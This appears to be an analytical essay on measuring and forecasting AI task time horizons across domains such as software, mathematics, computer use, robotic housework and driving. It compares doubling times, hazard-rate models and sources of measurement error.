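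80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.322

If three stretches of work each have an 80% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 0.8³, or about 51%, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ord's ratio predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, but METR's figure was 15 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considers the difference within the margin of error.

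A model can be equally reliable at each step in two domains and still have a much longer time horizon in one, if the steps there take people longer. Most OSWorld tasks need fewer than ten clicks or text entries and take a person about two minutes, so a person might perform one action every 11 seconds. A model with a 97-second horizon, the estimate for May 2025, would have a 50% chance of completing about nine actions in a row, which implies about an 8% chance of a fatal mistake on each. Suppose it also fails at 8% of the steps in programming, but each step takes a person 12 minutes. Its software horizon would then be about 100 minutes, or roughly 60 times longer. The 12-minute figure is a guess, and nobody appears to have measured it.

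Ord's model also predicts how steeply success rates fall as tasks get longer. Its ratio of 0.322 corresponds to a slope of about 0.85 in METR's formula. The table compares this slope with those estimated in different domains.

| Tasks | Slope per doubling of task length |
|---|---|
| MIT office survey | 0.08 |
| Business requests to Claude | About 0.17 |
| METR software suite | About 0.6 |
| OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 | About 0.6, but very uncertain |
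| **Constant failure rate** | **0.85** |
| Project Euler | 0.8 to 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | About 1.4 |

Software and Project Euler are reasonably close to the prediction, but office work is not. Models in the survey by Mertens and colleagues succeeded on 63% of one-hour tasks. If their failure rate per hour were constant, they would have succeeded on about 2.5% (0.63^8) of eight-hour tasks, but they succeeded on 57%. The longer tasks apparently gave the models few extra chances to fail. METR suspects the same is true of questions about longer videos. LiveCodeBench departs from the prediction in the other direction, probably because its hard problems need an insight that has little to do with the number of steps.

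### Does the failure rate change during a task?

Ord revised his view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve whose shape depends on a number k. The failure rate is constant if k = 1, falls during a task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was about 0.6 for most AI systems and 0.37 for people.

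If the failure rate does fall, AI systems will do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. People would do even better on very long tasks than an AI system with the same 50% horizon. The curves differ most at high reliability. The 99% horizon from Hamilton's curve is only a twentieth as long as the one from METR's, although both curves fit the data about equally well.

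However, the failure rate can fall across many tasks even if it stays constant within each one. Suppose that at every length, half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and each task has its own constant failure rate. As length increases, success on the hard tasks soon drops to almost nothing, so nearly all the remaining successes come from easy tasks, which have a low failure rate. The average failure rate then appears to fall, although no task's rate has changed. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper, and Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves can't rule it out.

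Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether the failure rate changes with task length. If each task has a constant failure rate, two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single attempt at a two-hour task. If both succeed more often than that, the failure rate rises with length. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five models with horizons of at least 100 minutes in the original data, the results pointed to a rising rate.

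The evidence for a rising rate is fragile. A fault that affects several attempts at once would produce the same pattern by making them succeed or fail together, so Zhao repeated the comparison using only attempts from separate batches. The result held for all five models in the original data, but for only three of the five that Zhao could test this way in the revised data. The result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks in the revised data that people had completed while being timed.

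A rising failure rate could mean that early mistakes cause later ones, or that a two-hour task is more than twice as hard as a one-hour task for some other reason. Researchers would need to test the same task at several lengths to tell these explanations apart. Until then, dependent steps are a plausible cause of the gaps between domains, but researchers can't tell from horizon data how many steps a task has.

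### Context that people already have

An employee who fixes a bug or answers an email draws on months of experience that a model may not have. Ho notes that models write good prose faster than any person, but a reply to a job inquiry or a request for feedback may depend on an earlier conversation or on the recipient's preferences. To give a model this context, a company might have to record its staff's in-person conversations, which would raise privacy problems.

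A model's horizon can depend heavily on which people are timed doing the tasks. On changes to METR's own code, timing the maintainers instead of outside contractors would make the horizon 5 to 18 times shorter.

This explanation predicts long horizons wherever the task description contains everything a person needs. Contest mathematics and the MIT office survey both fit that prediction. It also predicts that models will do worse in real jobs than on benchmarks in the same field, which agrees with OpenAI's results on its employees' tasks. METR's January note adds that the tasks in METR's suite are all self-contained and none involves interacting with a person, while most projects that take months require collaboration.

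Human familiarity with the setting explains little about the time horizons for computer use or robots, because the students who attempted OSWorld were also new to the software, and the human time for making coffee assumed an unfamiliar home.

### How much error the measurements contain

Some of the differences between domains come from how researchers measured the horizons. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known. ErnestScribbler instead included the uncertainty in those times when estimating horizons, allowing for small numbers of attempts, failed attempts, and tasks nobody completed. According to Fithian, human times are missing or unsuitable for 29% of the tasks in METR's revised suite, so METR uses expert estimates for those.

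Random errors mostly cancel out across many tasks, and they widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. Systematic errors, which don't cancel, could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

A comparison between domains isn't protected from timing errors in this way. If the people timed were 2.3 times too slow in one domain and 2.3 times too fast in the other, two equal horizons would appear to differ by a factor of 5.3. Even with timing as careful as METR's, a fivefold gap could be due to timing error alone. Other choices have effects of very different sizes.

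| Choice or error | Change in the estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| A modeling mistake that METR fixed in early 2026 | Up to 20% for recent models |
| Arithmetic instead of geometric mean of human times | About 25% |
| Counting failed human attempts | 28 to 47% |
| Using overall scores on METR's own tasks | Usually within 25%, always less than 2-fold |
| Systematically fast or slow people | 2.3-fold |
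| Timing contractors instead of maintainers | 5- to 18-fold |
| Counting 50 Project Euler solvers instead of one | 14- to 40-fold |

METR describes the modeling mistake in its note on assumptions and the effect of the arithmetic mean in its January note. These statistical choices affect the horizon much less than which people were timed. Using a proxy for human time can distort the estimate even more. One model's video horizon changed from five minutes to 54 minutes depending on whether the estimate used short or long videos.

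Extrapolating far beyond the lengths of the tasks tested can add another large error. For GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath, the choice of slope alone changed the estimated horizon about eightfold.

A critic commenting on the news site Transformer argues that the benchmarks in METR's comparison share the same faults: annotators guessed many of the task times, the tasks are unrealistic, and developers train their models for all of them. These are good reasons to doubt the horizon estimates, but they don't easily explain why horizons differ between domains. A fault would have to affect one domain much more than another to create a gap, since lengthening every horizon by the same factor leaves the ratios between them unchanged.

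### Which gaps are real?

The table compares the gaps with the errors that could plausibly have produced them.

| Comparison with software | Size of the gap | Could measurement explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics, spring 2025 | About 2-fold | Yes |
| Cybersecurity, early 2026 | Up to 4-fold | Yes |
| Computer use, spring 2025 | 40- to 100-fold shorter | Only part of it |
| Computer use, 2026 | 11- to 40-fold shorter | Most of it at the low end, part at the high end |
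| Simulated housework, 2026 | About 500-fold shorter | No |
| MIT office survey, late 2025 | About 600-fold longer | Yes |

In cybersecurity, changes in study design probably explain most of the rise in the time horizon from six minutes to more than three hours. The remaining difference between the cybersecurity and software horizons is smaller than the fivefold gap that timing errors alone could produce.

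In computer use, however, measurement cannot plausibly explain the 40-fold gap. It could do so only if the median OSWorld task took a person more than an hour instead of two minutes, and most of the tasks need only a few clicks. The skill of the people timed cannot explain the gap either. The OSWorld students were new to the software, just as METR's contractors were new to the code. Experienced users would have been faster, which would make the computer-use horizon even shorter.

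The housework gap is also far too large to be explained by measurement error. A robot with a horizon of four or five minutes could match the software horizon only if chores that operators finished in six minutes really took a person about 50 hours. The known errors inflate the robots' horizon, because the operators were slow and the robots had practiced the tasks.

The office survey has the largest gap in the table but the weakest evidence for it, because its curve is flat. For the leading models of late 2025, the 600-fold gap would disappear if the true success rate were about 20 percentage points lower. Lenient grading or overestimated task times could account for much of that.

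Where driving ranks among domains depends on which disengagements count as failures. In mid-2026, the horizon of Tesla's system was well below the best software horizons if every disengagement counted, but above many of them if only critical ones did.

The gaps for computer use and housework therefore need explaining. In computer use, better information about the screen accounts for a factor of about three. Human speed, the number of steps in each minute of work, and the shortage of training data could explain the rest, but no published experiment separates their effects. Researchers could write a text version of each desktop task with the same steps and time people on both versions. If models' horizons were still short on the text version, poor perception could not be the main cause. Training a model on thousands of similar desktop tasks and testing it on new ones would then show how much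 of the gap comes from a lack of training data.

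## Whether similar doubling times reflect one general trend

Time horizons differ between domains by factors of up to several hundred, but most estimates of their doubling time fall between two and six months. A single general trend in AI could explain the similar doubling times, with lagging domains at an earlier point on it. The similarity could also come from how researchers choose benchmarks and convert scores into time horizons.

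| Domain | Period | Doubling time | Source of human times | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2019 to 2025 | 6.4 months | Mostly timed attempts | High |
| Software | Since 2023 | 4.3 months | Mostly timed attempts | Fairly high |
| Software | November 2026 update | 3.6 months | Harder and longer tasks | Moderate |
| Software, SWE-bench Verified | To early 2025 | 2.3 months | Annotators' guesses | Low |
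| Contest mathematics, Mock AIME | To spring 2025 | About 3 months | Exam time limit | Low to moderate |
| Mathematics, Project Euler | 2025 to 2026 | 2.5 months | Fastest solvers | Moderate |
| Cybersecurity | Since 2024 | 4.7 to 5.7 months | Timed attempts and expert estimates | Moderate |
| Computer use | March 2025 to August 2026 | 3 to 4 months | Timed attempts on two different benchmarks | Low |
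| Driving, Tesla | To mid-2025 | About 20 months | Distance driven | Moderate, for one product |
| Driving, Tesla | May 2025 to June 2026 | Under 6 months | Distance driven | Low, mostly one jump |
| Simulated housework | 2025 to 2026 | 4.5 to 9 months | Remote-control demonstrations | Low, two contests |
| Office tasks | 2024 to 2025 | 2.7 months | Workers' estimates | Very low, nearly flat curve |

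METR's announcement of its July 2025 study, which Orban (2025) reposted, gives a median doubling time of about four months across nine benchmarks, with a range of 2.5 to 17 months. The study itself gives about 0.6 doublings a year for driving, or one every 20 months. Rounding can't explain the difference between 17 and 20 months, because a 17-month doubling time would be 0.7 doublings a year. Driving was by far the slowest domain at either rate, so both figures probably describe it and come from slightly different calculations.

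Evidence of acceleration has to come from one set of tasks, as in the table's first two rows. Orban took the four-month median as proof that progress had sped up from METR's earlier seven-month doubling time. But the seven-month figure describes software since 2019, while the median mixes many subjects and often covers only recent models.

### The case for a common cause

Developers now train one general-purpose model and sell it for programming, mathematics, office work and computer use. When they train its successor with more computing power and better methods, performance in all of these domains can improve at once.

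*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a simple way in which this could make time horizons grow exponentially. Suppose a task has n independent steps and a model makes a fatal mistake on each with probability ε. The longest task it completes with probability q then satisfies

(1 − ε)ⁿ = q, so n ≈ ln(1/q) / ε

A model that fails at 1% of steps has an even chance of completing 69 steps without failing, and halving its error rate raises the number of steps to 138. Error rates typically fall in proportion to C⁻ᵃ, where C is training compute and a is a constant. If compute doubles every D months, the horizon doubles every D/a months.

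This explains why horizons would grow exponentially in many domains, but not why they would grow at the same rate, because the constant a can differ between domains. If compute doubled every six months, a value of 1.5 would give a doubling time of four months and a value of 0.3 would give one of 20 months. Similar doubling times therefore require similar values of a as well as a shared supply of compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* also cites analyses in which time horizon followed a power law in compute, although some of the horizons were inferred from benchmark scores.

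Better algorithms spread between domains in much the same way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that algorithms account for 46% of the growth in software horizons (plausible range 31 to 71%) and compute for the rest. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the doubling time would lengthen from the 131 days seen since 2023 to about 285. If growth in other domains has the same causes, it should slow at the same time.

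Some failures in computer use also look like general weaknesses. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents usually handle individual actions well but forget constraints, miss information that arrives during a task and skip checks. They spend less than 7% of their effort noticing and repairing mistakes. A model that improved at these things would probably also do better on long programming tasks.

### Scores that rise together

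Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

These figures are weaker evidence of a common cause than they seem. Almost any benchmark will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one, so two abilities that improved for unrelated reasons would still be correlated. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations. A better test would be whether, among models released at about the same time, those unusually good at one kind of task are also unusually good at others.

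Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* comes closer to that test. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation. One general component accounted for about half of the variation. A smaller component, only borderline significant, distinguished models that were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Several Claude models scored highest on it, hence the name "Claudiness".

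OSWorld has one of the largest weights on this second component but is not among the 12 benchmarks that make up 80% of the general component's weight. Computer use may therefore follow the general trend less closely than science questions or programming do. The evidence is weak, because many models had no score on many benchmarks and Epoch AI filled the gaps using the scores of similar models. Filling gaps this way may also make the general component look stronger than it is.

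A large general component has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent", and either would make scores rise together. In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, each skill needs separate work, and developers do all of that work because customers want models with many skills.

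If similar doubling times reflect one deep ability, a domain that developers neglect should improve anyway, but if the similarity is contingent on developers' efforts, that domain should stall. In 2025, Epoch AI regarded the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Claude models have since proved major theorems, but it's unclear whether that improvement came from general ability or from training on mathematics.

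If scores on a benchmark of some unusual skill rose with general capability, that could help show that similar doubling times reflect one general trend. But outsiders don't know what developers have included in training, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual for a model.

### Epoch AI's common scale

The general component is also the basis of a combined capability scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks with the formula

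score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The method can compare two models with no benchmark in common by using other models that share a benchmark with each. It resembles item response theory but uses overall scores instead of results on single questions. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it now calculates from 41 benchmarks.

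The formula contains neither human times nor release dates, yet capability rose roughly in a straight line over time. The best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. To relate this scale to time horizons, Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of METR's software horizons, using about 60% of the models. On the remaining models, R² was 0.85. The resulting conversion is

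horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | METR's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes | About 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 1.8 hours | 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3.0 hours | 2.3 hours |

A yearly gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by 7.6, which means it doubles every 4.1 months. The main text of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a doubling time of about five months, but a footnote gives about four. The confidence interval for the yearly gain corresponds to doubling times of 3.4 to 5.0 months.

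The trend has predicted software horizons well since then. Extended from GPT-5's three-hour horizon in August 2025, it gives about 38 hours for November 2026, with a range of 24 to 66 hours because the growth rate is uncertain. The horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra that month was about a working week.

This supports a link between broad benchmark scores and software horizons. It doesn't show that horizons in other domains double every four months, because the conversion into minutes is based entirely on METR's software tasks. Like BRIDGE, the conversion gives each model a single horizon for every kind of work. Ho and colleagues also say that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so the scale provides little evidence about physical work or management.

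The differences between predicted and actual scores show some specialization. Claude models did better than the scale predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Overall, though, one number predicted scores well, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

### Nine benchmarks are not nine independent estimates

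The trends for METR's nine benchmarks include many of the same models, so they share many release dates. If two strong models happened to come out close together, growth would look faster in several domains at once. Thomas Kwa also supplied the human times for Mock AIME, MATH and LiveCodeBench. METR assumed a slope of 0.6 for at least OSWorld, MATH and RLBench, and if the true slopes are steeper, its estimated growth rates for all three are too high.

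The loss of information from shared errors can be large. If n estimates are equally precise and their errors have a correlation of r, their average is only as precise as the average of this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the nine benchmarks' doubling times had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, they would provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent benchmarks. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but the agreement between the doubling times is weaker evidence of one general trend than it first appears.

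The choice of benchmarks may also favor areas where AI improves quickly. METR suggests that people may build benchmarks where they expect progress within months. It also doesn't know whether horizons for real work differ from benchmark horizons by a constant factor, which would leave the doubling time unchanged, or grow more slowly.

Similar doubling times can also arise because benchmarks tend to saturate on similar schedules. Ho and colleagues note that recent benchmarks tend to saturate within one to two years. On the invented benchmark with tasks of 2, 8 and 32 minutes, a rise in score from 5% to 95% corresponds to between 7 and 11 doublings of the time horizon, depending on the slope. If that rise takes one to two years, the doubling time must be between about 1 and 3.5 months, whatever the subject. In a domain with a doubling time of 20 months, scores would barely rise over the same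 period, and the benchmark would attract less attention.

Driving avoids several of these problems. Its data come from roads instead of a benchmark, it needs no assumed slope, and Tesla's system is separate from the general-purpose language models. Its time horizon also grew more slowly than any other domain's up to mid-2025. This could mean that the common trend is limited to language models and the domains where they are used, or that benchmarks exaggerate growth. Driving can't separate these explanations because it differs from the other domains in both respects. Its growth has been faster since then, but that result depends too much on one software version to settle the matter.

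### Doublings are not equal steps

Two domains can have the same doubling time even if their AI systems improve at very different speeds, because the doubling time depends on both how quickly success rates rise over time and how steeply they fall as tasks get longer. The table shows how often a system would succeed a year later on tasks where it initially succeeds half the time.

| Domain | Doubling time | Slope | Success rate after one year |
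|---|---|---|---|
| Software since 2023 | 4.3 months | 0.6 | 84% |
| Project Euler | 2.5 months | 0.8 to 1.4 | 98% or more |
| Office tasks | 2.7 months | 0.09 | 60% |
| Driving to mid-2025 | 20 months | Constant failure rate | 63% |

Office tasks and Project Euler have nearly the same doubling time, but a year of progress has a small effect on office tasks and almost eliminates failure on Project Euler. Measured by the effect of a year's progress, office work improved about as slowly as driving.

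Even within one domain, doublings can also represent different amounts of improvement. In their reanalysis of METR's software tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks get hardly more difficult for AI as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes, a range of 3.9 doublings. When a model's horizon rises from 4 to 15 minutes, its chance of success changes little at any task length.

If desktop tasks have the same flat range, nearly four of the five doublings in the computer-use time horizon since March 2025 required little improvement, and growth should slow now that the horizon has passed 30 minutes. Nobody has tested this, and the flat range could be specific to METR's collection of tasks.

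Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that METR's measured horizons have grown exponentially. METR's formula draws a straight line through the flat range, so its horizons closely follow the models' general ability on the tasks. The trend may therefore be a better record of ability than of the task lengths plotted. The relation between time and difficulty also may not stay linear for tasks longer than those METR has tested.

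Epoch AI's scale has the same problem. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that the size of the scale's steps depends on the statistical model, as with IQ. A rise in IQ from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. A straight line on Epoch AI's scale therefore shows regular progress by that measure, but it can't show that the underlying capability grew by the same amount each year.

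### Three futures for a lagging domain

If a domain's horizon is G times shorter than the software horizon and both double every T months, the domain's lag in time is

lag = T × log₂ G

A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, the lag is about 23 months, which agrees with METR's estimate that computer use was roughly two years behind.

If the lag stays constant, computer use will repeat the history of software about two years later. If its horizon grows faster, it will eventually catch up, but with doubling times of three months for computer use and four for software, closing a 50-fold gap would take more than five and a half years. The computer-use horizon could also stagnate because of some obstacle that general progress doesn't remove.

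The table starts from METR's estimate of two minutes in March 2025. It uses a doubling time of 20 months, the early rate for driving, to represent near-stagnation.

| Future for computer use | Doubling time | September 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch-up | 3 months | 2.1 hours | 4.3 hours |
| Constant lag | 4 months | 45 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Near-stagnation | 20 months | 3.7 minutes | 4.1 minutes |

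Four months is a reasonable estimate of the doubling time for software over this period. The software time horizon rose from 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to about 40 hours in November 2026, doubling every 4.3 months on average.

### Has computer use kept pace?

*Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that the best agents scored above 85% on OSWorld-Verified by July 2026. That is too high to locate a time horizon, so the test has to rely on the longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

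In Anthropic's results for a revised set of these tasks, released in August 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 41.7% and Claude Opus 5 scored 39.6%, counting only full completions, according to Vellum, a software company. If the revised tasks take people about as long as the originals, METR's formula gives horizons of 56 and 50 minutes at a slope of 0.6. Opus 5's score on the earlier leaderboard gave 64 minutes. Steel, which maintains a leaderboard for the benchmark, warns that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with official ones because the company changed some tasks and the grading.

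Fable 5.1 appeared around 1 September, the date of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Its computer-use horizon of 56 minutes is close to the 45 minutes expected for that month if the lag is constant. To reach the 76 minutes expected for December, the horizon would have to grow by less than half a doubling in three months. It was therefore on course to pass an hour by the end of the year, and may already have done so.

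The evidence rules out near-stagnation over this period. Even if the 56-minute horizon were overestimated by a factor of three, the true horizon would still be about five times the near-stagnation prediction. An error in the starting figure wouldn't explain the gap either, because starting at four minutes instead of two would raise the prediction only to about seven and a half minutes.

This test can't distinguish a constant lag from slow catch-up. If the horizon in March 2025 was one minute rather than two, a doubling time of three months would give 64 minutes in September 2026, which fits the result about as well as a constant lag starting from two minutes. In June 2026, the best model had a horizon of about 15 minutes, while a constant lag would have meant 27, so the same test run then would have suggested a growing lag.

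A good prediction doesn't show why computer use kept pace with software. Developers invested in agents that could operate computers, so either a shared underlying ability or separate work on each skill could have produced the result. Agents also complete many desktop tasks by writing code, which ties their progress on those tasks to software more directly than a general trend would.

METR cautioned in 2025 that computer use was almost the only domain it had examined with a short horizon, so it couldn't tell whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate. It still thought that horizons of seconds to minutes might grow to days or weeks within five years. Going from two minutes to a 40-hour week takes 10.2 doublings, so doing it in five years would require a doubling time under six months. At 20 months per doubling, the same growth would take 17 years.

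No current trend can rule out a later plateau. METR has seen no slowdown in software horizons, but notes that a curve that eventually levels off looks exponential in its early part.

Simulated housework could provide a harder test, because robots can't replace most of the physical work with code. Its horizon in 2026 was four or five minutes, about 500 times shorter than the software horizon. That is a lag of three years if the software horizon doubles every four months. If the lag stays constant, the housework horizon should double at the same rate and reach an hour about 15 months after the 2026 contest. If it doubles every nine months instead, reaching an hour would take nearly three years.
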